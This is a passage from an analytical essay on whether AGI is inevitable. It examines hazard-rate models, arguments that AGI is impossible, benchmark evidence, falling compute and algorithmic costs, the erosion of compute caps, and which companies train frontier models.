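So far the calculation has assumed that civilisation lasts forever. Suppose instead that the yearly hazard is 1% for AGI and 0.2% for the end of civilisation, and that both stay constant. The chance that one or the other happens in a given year is about 1.2%, and AGI accounts for five sixths of that. So AGI comes first about 83% of the time, and the other 17% of the time civilisation ends without it. If the hazard of AGI starts at 1% but shrinks by 2% a year, the same risk to civilisation lowers the probability of AGI from 39% to about 36%.

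The 0.2% figure is only an illustration, and published estimates vary greatly with what they measure. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* puts the chance of such an exchange at around 0.38% a year, but a nuclear exchange need not end civilisation. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile* cites estimates of between 0.005% and 1% per century for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. The top of that range is about 0.01% a year. If the chance of AGI were a constant 1% a year, AGI would still come first 99% of the time. Other catastrophes would add to the risk, but catastrophe is a weak reason to doubt that AGI will come unless the yearly chance of AGI is itself very low.

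Conditional inevitability sets these cases aside, but it doesn't exclude every event that could prevent AGI. People might establish a world order that could prevent it permanently. If that and AGI each had a 1% chance of happening each year, each would look inevitable on its own, but only one could happen, and the two would be equally likely. Borretti makes a related point that people can extend trends into several mutually exclusive futures, such as machine superintelligence or uploaded human minds. The argument from accumulating odds works only if nothing can permanently prevent AGI before it arrives. The two sides disagree partly about whether such a barrier is possible, so a defender of inevitability can't simply assume that it isn't.

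### What raises and lowers the hazard

The hazard could fall for several reasons. Inspectors could learn from experience and get better instruments. A norm against building AGI could strengthen until, after a century without it, most researchers would never consider building it. People could also lose interest, particularly if narrower systems gave them most of what they wanted. But cheaper computing allows more groups to attempt the project, and knowledge spreads between groups through published research and trained staff.

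These forces act at the same time, and the hazard falls only if the restraining ones are stronger. If the number of groups able to attempt AGI grew by 10% a year, enforcement would have to cut each group's chance of success by about 9% a year to keep the hazard level, and by about 11% a year to make it shrink by 2% a year. If enforcement did not improve, a hazard that started at 0.1% a year and grew by 5% a year would lead to an even chance of AGI after about 73 years, compared with almost 700 years if the hazard stayed at 0.1%.

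In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) gives an example in which the hazard falls for a different reason. He treats each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. Each failure is evidence that the task is hard, so the estimated chance for the next year falls. In one of his central cases, the estimate starts at 1 in 300, and by his formula it becomes 1 in 301, 1 in 302 and so on. These fractions shrink like those in the last row of the table, and their sum is also infinite. Davidson therefore notes that his models imply AGI will eventually arrive, provided that the inputs to research increase without limit.

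He then allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible. If this has an initial probability of 20%, the failures up to 2020 raise it to 23% in the same case. The eventual probability of AGI is then at most 77%, however long people try. Any other chance, fixed from the start, that the hazard is zero forever would also limit the eventual probability.

Davidson's estimates also show how strongly the hazard depends on effort. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years as trials, 8% when he counted growth in total researcher-years, and 15% when he counted growth in the computation used for the largest systems. The last two are higher because both inputs were increasing quickly. His framework deliberately ignores evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, so these figures are a poor guide to dates. But in the version that counts computation, a freeze on the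 size of the largest systems would stop the trials and make the modeled hazard zero, though the real hazard would not be zero if methods kept improving.

For critics of inevitability to be right, the hazard must keep falling, and fast enough, for as long as civilisation lasts. That would be hard for human institutions to achieve. It seems more likely that the hazard would level off, since any government can collapse and any inspectorate can become corrupt. Defenders need the hazard only to stay above some fixed level greater than zero, however low. At 0.01% a year, however, the probability of AGI is about 10% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000, so a civilisation that lasted a few thousand years and then ended for other reasons could easily never build it.

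### Whether the long run matters

Borretti would consider most of this irrelevant. He writes that people cannot control what the world looks like in a million years, but have some control over what companies build now. He also demands that anyone who calls AGI inevitable name a period, and the numbers support that demand because the odds depend heavily on the period chosen. At a constant 1% a year, the probability of AGI is about 5% within five years and over 99% within 500.

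A defender can reply that the hazard may not be small. If it were 20% a year, the probability would be 67% within five years and 89% within ten, periods that governments do plan for. The reply is fair, but it relies on an estimate of the present hazard, and the argument about unlimited time does not help with that estimate.

A permanent ban would also have to work every year, and some supporters of a ban accept this. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no, because researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to create AI in the end, or some rogue actor would get round the ban. The page is about superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies to AGI. The page also says that humanity does not have to delay superintelligence forever, because other technologies, including biotechnology, are advancing too and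 might offer another way out.

If such a way out exists, a ban needs to last only until people reach it, so its odds depend on the total risk over that period. Over a century, a ban with a 1% risk of failing each year would probably fail, but one with a 0.1% yearly risk would have about a 90% chance of lasting.

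## Whether AGI can be built at all

Most of the calculations about yearly odds assume that AGI is possible. If it isn't, nobody needs a ban to prevent it.

### The argument from the brain

The usual argument for premise 1 is that human beings have general intelligence, which depends on their brains, and brains are physical systems. So at least one kind of physical system can have general intelligence, and the laws of nature allow it.

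Premise 1 requires more than this, because it is about what people can build. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human brain, and each brain then needs about twenty years of growth and learning. The premise holds only if something other than living tissue can do what the brain does. People must also be able to find a design that works, either by understanding the mind or by a search that doesn't require understanding it. The search and the finished machine must need no more time, energy and material than people can supply.

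Defenders often support the claim about living tissue with a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the resulting argument in order to reject it:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Its state changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time t by the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the energies and interactions of its parts and ħ is a constant of nature.
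3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, so it could simulate a brain as precisely as anyone liked.

Landgrebe and Smith have argued since 2022 that AGI is mathematically impossible, though they accept that the mind is physical. They object, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also argue that a simulation would need the value of H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the brain's surroundings, and that nobody could obtain these. This is a good reason to think that people will never copy a brain particle by particle. Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one of the courses a brain might take, and so could not predict an open environment. But every living person also follows only one course and is still intelligent.

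An exact copy is also much more than AGI requires. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Rapaport (2024) distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour from emulating it. A simulation produces the same outputs by any method, while an emulation also reproduces the steps in between. Most AI researchers want only simulation. Rapaport adds that there is no generic human brain to copy and that people's abilities vary, so an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

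### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's own argument, which does not depend on copying particles, is that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody can model it adequately, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models. They believe nobody can adequately model complex systems, by which they mean systems that evolve, never settle into equilibrium and behave differently in different contexts. They count both the human mind and the world in which it acts as complex systems.

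The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one history, followed for long enough, has the same average as all possible histories taken together. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average across all gamblers grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting sum. But a typical gambler wins half the rounds and loses half, which multiplies their wealth by 0.9 every two rounds and leaves about 0.5% of the starting sum after 100 rounds.

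This matters for AI because developers train models on examples from the past. Statistical theory guarantees that a model which does well on its training examples will do well on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. People keep encountering situations that fall outside it. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no trained model will ever handle new situations the way people do.

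Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. A model may succeed without a guarantee that it will. People also learn from a limited past, and no theorem guarantees that they will cope with the future. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such processes without preparation. By that definition, one physical system, the brain, can already do it, so they need to explain why no machine could.

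Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot capture complex systems. Rapaport replies that they have shown this only for existing mathematics, since their own book says that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model". To establish impossibility, they would have to rule out every type that anyone might invent. He also notes that they come close to defining complex systems as systems that nobody can model predictively, and that a textbook they cite calls such systems algorithmic. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, but they offer no proof of this sweeping claim about all future mathematics.

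Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs accurate prediction. The book's standard for self-driving cars is reliability that only mathematical proof could give, but human drivers don't meet that standard, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Similarly, people hold conversations without being able to predict them.

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise a common argument for AGI. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, and some people infer that a network could therefore represent intelligent behaviour. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite amount of data would find them.

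### Whether anyone could find AGI by training

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most rigorous attempt to show that training cannot produce AGI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that AGI is possible in principle, but claim to prove that making it by learning from human behaviour is infeasible in practice.

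They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples of situations paired with what people do in them. A string of n binary digits describes each situation. From the examples, the engineer must find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B(s) is the set of things a person might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If 4 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 0.4% of the time, and the program has to succeed slightly more often than that. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the probability of success meets the same condition.

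Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways too. The data contain no errors or bias, the engineer may use any method anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is certain to exist. They prove that the problem is still intractable, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. This means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. If the time doubled with each extra digit, for example, a situation of 60 digits would take about 10¹⁸ steps and one of 100 digits about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, the theorem relies on the assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

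The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. A solver receives examples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. It is told that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss, and it must say which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If the best program did clearly better than chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and otherwise it would not. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no such learning method exists.

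*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds that this proof does not establish its conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof lets the examples come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including ones that have nothing to do with people. The theorem therefore shows only that no method can learn everything. Computer scientists already knew this, since nobody can learn to predict a good cryptographic code from examples.

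Human behaviour is far more orderly than that. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow grammar. A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases that matter, so a method suited to those cases may work even if a general one would not. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is a trivial task.

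Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including those whose results nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. When they work on paper, they write down intermediate steps, which make the procedure easier to learn, and the complex algorithms they do carry out probably already exist as computer code that a model could learn from. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is easy to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

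The theorem also concerns a different goal from AGI. Dr. Ingenia's program must do what people would do, so it would fail if it found a better answer than any person would give. An AGI needs human abilities, but it could acquire some of them without imitating anyone. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) recounts how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It played roughly 200 million games against itself, after which neither people nor earlier programs could compete with it. No computer could search every possible game of Go, but AlphaGo Zero didn't need to, because it only had to play better than its opponents. General intelligence is much harder to practise in this way, because most tasks in life have no score.

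Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable procedure for building it and a proof that the procedure works. This standard is too strict, because engineers rarely have a proof of success before they succeed. They are right, though, that steady improvement doesn't guarantee that the rest of the task is feasible. Evolution produced general intelligence, so at least one natural process can do it. But it took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so this is weak evidence about what people can do in decades.

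### The wrong route

Many well-known sceptics make a much narrower claim. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, companies are spending their money on the wrong design, and AGI will have to wait until somebody finds a better one. That would be evidence against AGI arriving soon, but not against premise 1.

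Sublime's doubts go further and cover deep neural networks in general, though he still claims only that they are poor candidates for AGI, not that AGI is impossible. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat leading players of the video game *StarCraft II*. It could initially play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it knew, whereas even weak human players adapt easily to a new map. This was a fair criticism of a system from 2019, but newer systems adapt much better.

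### What current systems show

Landgrebe and Smith predict that if evaluators test machines on problems from outside the training data and keep renewing those problems, the results will show that machines cannot cope with what is absent from their training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games that come without instructions, approximates such a test. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored below 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI.

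This is substantial evidence against the prediction. It isn't conclusive, because all the games belong to one family, and developers had six months to prepare their models for games of that kind. Landgrebe and Smith argue that any fixed benchmark tests performance on a fixed distribution, and so reveals little about performance in an open world.

Landgrebe and Smith also list reasons to distrust high benchmark scores. Some models could reproduce the reference solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, which suggests that they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after an audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve. But some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which would make models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and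 Smith acknowledge that faulty benchmarks do not show that AGI is impossible.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. The tasks are mostly about software, and a model that succeeds half the time is not dependable. Still,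 a rise from minutes to many hours in three years does not look like progress that is nearing a mathematical limit.

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated impressive results like these. They write that models will keep making errors in exponentially many situations, however good they seem, and that anyone who finds a model very human-like has not tested it critically enough. The first claim relies on the theorem in which Guerzhoy identified a gap, and the second would let them dismiss almost any success.

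None of this establishes that AGI exists. OpenAI claims that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not calling the model AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputes the label. A high score on one benchmark cannot show that a system matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. But it makes it harder to believe that some essential part of intelligence, such as dealing with the unfamiliar, is impossible for any machine.

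### What forecasters expect

Few forecasters give much weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

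The other 20% covers the possibility that AGI is impossible, but also that it is permanently banned, that civilisation collapses first, that AGI arrives after 2100, or that the panel cannot agree on whether it has arrived. So this forecast leaves at most a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and probably a good deal less.

An older survey by the research group AI Impacts excluded some of these cases by asking researchers to assume that science continues without disruption, which is close to the condition in conditional inevitability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the 2,778 researchers gave a combined 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. When they were asked about machines being able to do every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are about nearly the same ability, so the 69-year gap suggests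 that the researchers had no firm view of the date. Neither answer gives the probability that machines will never reach that ability.

One well-known estimate looks far more pessimistic. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Condition | Chance |
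|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
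| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that almost any list of ten uncertain conditions will produce a low figure, and invite readers to substitute their own numbers. Their result is also specific to AI that does nearly all human work, including physical work, at or below human cost. An AGI that only had to match people at cognitive tasks, at any price, would not need low running costs, robots or an enormous expansion of industry. The remaining estimates multiply to about 9%, though this is only a rough guide because each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

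Neither figure is an estimate of whether AGI will ever arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI is possible and likely, and expect much better odds after 2043. Most of their conditions are hard to meet because of the deadline. A war or depression that delayed AGI past 2043 would count as a failure in their calculation, but people could resume the work afterwards.

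## Falling costs of building AI

Even if AGI is possible, building it might cost more than anyone will ever pay. Premise 2 assumes that the cost keeps falling. Developers do pay less each year for a given amount of computing, and they need less of it to train a model of a given ability. Customers also pay less to use such a model, which makes AGI more worth building but no cheaper to build.

### The price of computing

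Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of new AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Individual chips have become more expensive, but their performance has risen faster than their price. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance.

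*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares Nvidia's best data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. The chips' speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, rose by 69% a year, and their launch prices rose by 23% a year. This implies about 37% more computing per dollar each year, before adjusting for inflation.

Demand can push prices up for a while. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by spring 2026 the price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, had risen by 40% as AI companies competed for capacity. IntuitionLabs, a commercial site, found that several providers' list prices were still rising in October. A shortage like this can delay a project, but it is weak evidence of what computing will cost in twenty years.

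### How much computing a given ability takes

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the training compute for a fixed level of performance falls each year. If the factor is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. A 2025 study by Ho and others, which also captured some of the gains from post-training, estimated a factor of 6. Amodei guessed about 4 that year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. All these figures are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives ranges of 1.5 to 64 for the first study and 2 to 50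 for the second. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and his own method wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. His best guess for all training is now 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found even faster progress. For a range of scores on a combined set of benchmarks, he measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was nearly 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, which shows how much a few unusual models can distort the method. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval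 of 2 to 200. In a discussion of the paper, a critic who called the method unreliable still forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

### The price of using a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some earlier estimates were as high as a factor of 1,000, but they used the price per token (a word or fragment of a word), and newer models often produce many more tokens per answer.

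Part of the fall came from competition between providers. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so no provider can charge much more than the cost of computing. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

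Over the same period, the price of running the best models rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, coincided with higher spending per test.

### How better methods erode a compute cap

Algorithmic progress makes a legal cap on training compute less effective at preventing AGI. Suppose a government sets the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP and training methods become 3 times as efficient each year. After five years, efficiency will have risen by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, so a legal training run could achieve what would have required about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap was set. If methods become only 1.3 times as efficient each year, the five-year factor is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7.

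To keep the permitted ability constant, the government would have to divide the cap by the same factor every year. The last column of the table shows how many chips would use up the reduced cap in 100 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Using up the original cap in that time would take about 2,900 such chips.

| Yearly improvement in methods | What a run of 10²⁵ FLOP matches after five years | Cap needed by then to keep ability constant | Chips that reach this cap in 100 days |
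|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 780 |
| 2.1 times | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 71 |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²² | 12 |
| 6 times | 7.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | Fewer than 1 |

Inspectors could probably find a data centre with 2,900 advanced chips, but they would have much more trouble finding twelve, which fit into two ordinary AI servers. A cap on training compute that falls quickly enough to keep pace with better algorithms therefore becomes harder to enforce every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and expect models trained at that limit to keep improving. They would let governments adjust the cap and would restrict research into better algorithms.

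Cheaper chips make it cheaper to break the law, but they do not change what a lawful run can achieve, because the cap limits operations rather than spending. If methods improve by a factor of 3 each year and computing per dollar grows by 49%, the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A project that costs $100 million today would then cost about $56,000 after five years. If methods improve by a factor of 1.3 each year instead, it would cost about $3.7 million.

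How long a cap on computing could delay AGI depends on how much computing AGI needs, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. A fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would then delay it by about 8 years if methods became 3 times as efficient each year, 12 years if they became 2.1 times as efficient, and 35 years if they became 1.3 times as efficient.

### Catching up and going further

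These calculations treat all algorithmic progress alike, but Scher distinguishes catching up with an ability that some model already has from advancing the frontier. His estimates of 16 to 60 times a year cover only catching up, which is easier because developers already know that the goal is achievable and the methods may have leaked or been published. Developers can also train a weaker model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example named DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's ability and took about 3% as much computing to train.

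Distillation requires an existing model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has ever trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce the best existing model with less compute but can't produce a better one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A worldwide cap on training compute would therefore remove one of the main sources of rapid catch-up, although developers could still learn from any larger models trained before the cap began.

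The fastest estimates are thus poor evidence for premise 2, since whoever builds the first AGI will have no earlier one to copy. These estimates do show that many others could probably afford to build one within a few years of the first.

Reaching new abilities has become more expensive so far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 4.1 times a year in the training compute of notable models. If computing per dollar grows by only 49% a year, spending on each run has to grow by about 2.8 times a year to sustain that growth. Each generation of chip factories has also tended to cost more than the last, and one that makes the most advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars. Rising spending at the frontier is compatible with premise 2, but if developers had to stop increasing it before they reached AGI, they would have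 to wait for better methods and cheaper chips.

### Whether methods would improve as fast under a cap

Ho estimates that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while developers were also increasing training compute very quickly. To find the sources of this progress, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Compared with the LSTM, an older type of network, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Including published estimates for better data and other changes raised the total to about 76.

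They then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023, they calculated that training efficiency had grown 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from two changes that help more at larger scales: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

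Researchers invented the transformer only once, in 2017, but its measured benefit kept growing because developers kept training larger models. Under a fixed cap this growth would stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difference with two simple formulas for capability C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

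In the usual formula, C = A × T, capability (C) is the quality of algorithms (A) multiplied by the amount of computing (T), so better algorithms always help. If T stays at 100 and A rises from 50 to 100 and then to 1,000, capability rises from 5,000 to 10,000 and then to 100,000. If A is replaced in the formula by min(A, T), the smaller of the two, capability rises from 5,000 to 10,000 and stays there until computing increases. This is a deliberately extreme case, since many real improvements in algorithms help at every scale.

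Small-scale experiments give some idea of how fast methods improve without growth in compute. The factor of 76 over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a similar rate by a different method. The study took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Efficiency rose by 1.57 times a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a factor of 12 and better models a factor of 3.7. At 1.57 times a year, a training run capped at 10²⁵ FLOP would after five years match a run using about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

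These rates may be too low for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a million times larger than Patel and Han's largest runs. They point out that many changes to models were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a small experiment cannot detect. Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion about large scales also depends on a long extrapolation, since they trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Ho finds their result persuasive but not decisive. He notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data probably explains this.

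A cap on computing power would also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more computing power every year. If they knew that it would never increase, they would have good reason to look for improvements that work within the limit.

That search would be harder without large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues worry that researchers may also abandon an idea that looks unimpressive in a small test before finding out what it could do. A comment on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* claims that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared without cheaper computing, because researchers found them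 through trial and error they could not otherwise have afforded. But the same discussion includes the concession that limits on hardware will not be enough if people wait long enough.

A lasting cap would probably slow algorithmic progress to well below a factor of 3 a year. These studies contain no evidence that it would stop progress, and even a factor of 1.3 a year compounds to about 14 in one decade and 190 in two.

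### How far costs can fall

Neither chips nor algorithms can improve forever. For decades, manufacturers made chips faster mainly by shrinking transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic, but transistors cannot be made smaller than atoms. Chips have also approached the largest area that manufacturing equipment can print in one piece. Nvidia responded by joining two pieces of silicon into one processor, which adds computing power but also increases the cost of silicon per processor.

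Much of the recent improvement came from specialisation. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit performance of AI hardware grew by 36% a year excluding tensor cores, which are circuits designed for the multiplications that neural networks use. Another source was less precise arithmetic, since halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles the speed. Designers have already gone from 32 bits to 4 for some purposes, so they can halve the number only twice more before they reach a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains will continue. They also found that the speed at which the best chips exchange data with their memory grew by only 30% a year, less than half the growth rate of their arithmetic speed, so processors may spend more of their time waiting for data. Power consumption has risen from 171 watts per chip in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

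Improvements in algorithms may also have limits. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traces many families of algorithms across computer science. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families discovered before then, but the share fell in later decades. One possible reason is that some algorithms were already as efficient as mathematics allows. Gains from better data are limited too, because Patel and Han's collections are mostly selections from the same copy of the web, and filtering a fixed stock of text can improve it only so much. Model-generated text might add to the stock, but Patel and Han did not test this.

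If AI methods improve more slowly each year, their total improvement may be finite even if it never stops. Suppose methods become 3 times as efficient in the first year, which is about 1.6 doublings, and each later year brings a fifth fewer doublings than the one before. The total gain would never exceed 7.9 doublings, or a factor of 243. Developers limited to 10²⁵ FLOP could then never achieve more than 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP achieves today. If AGI needed 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, that cap would prevent it permanently.

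No one knows whether the limits would prevent AGI. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence can run on very little power in at least one physical form. People may never get close to that efficiency with silicon, but they may not have to, since the cost only needs to fall to what one determined government or company is willing to pay.

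## The number of capable actors and the size of the reward

Cheaper computing brings AGI closer only if someone who can afford to build it also wants to. Premise 3 is that there will always be such actors. There are few of them now, but the reward that attracts them is very large.

### Who can train a frontier model

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's original GPT-4 scores 126. The table shows May 2026 scores for models from nine companies.

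| Company | Country | Model and release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 159 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 157 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 156 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 152 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, April 2026 | 150 |
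| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 150 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147 |
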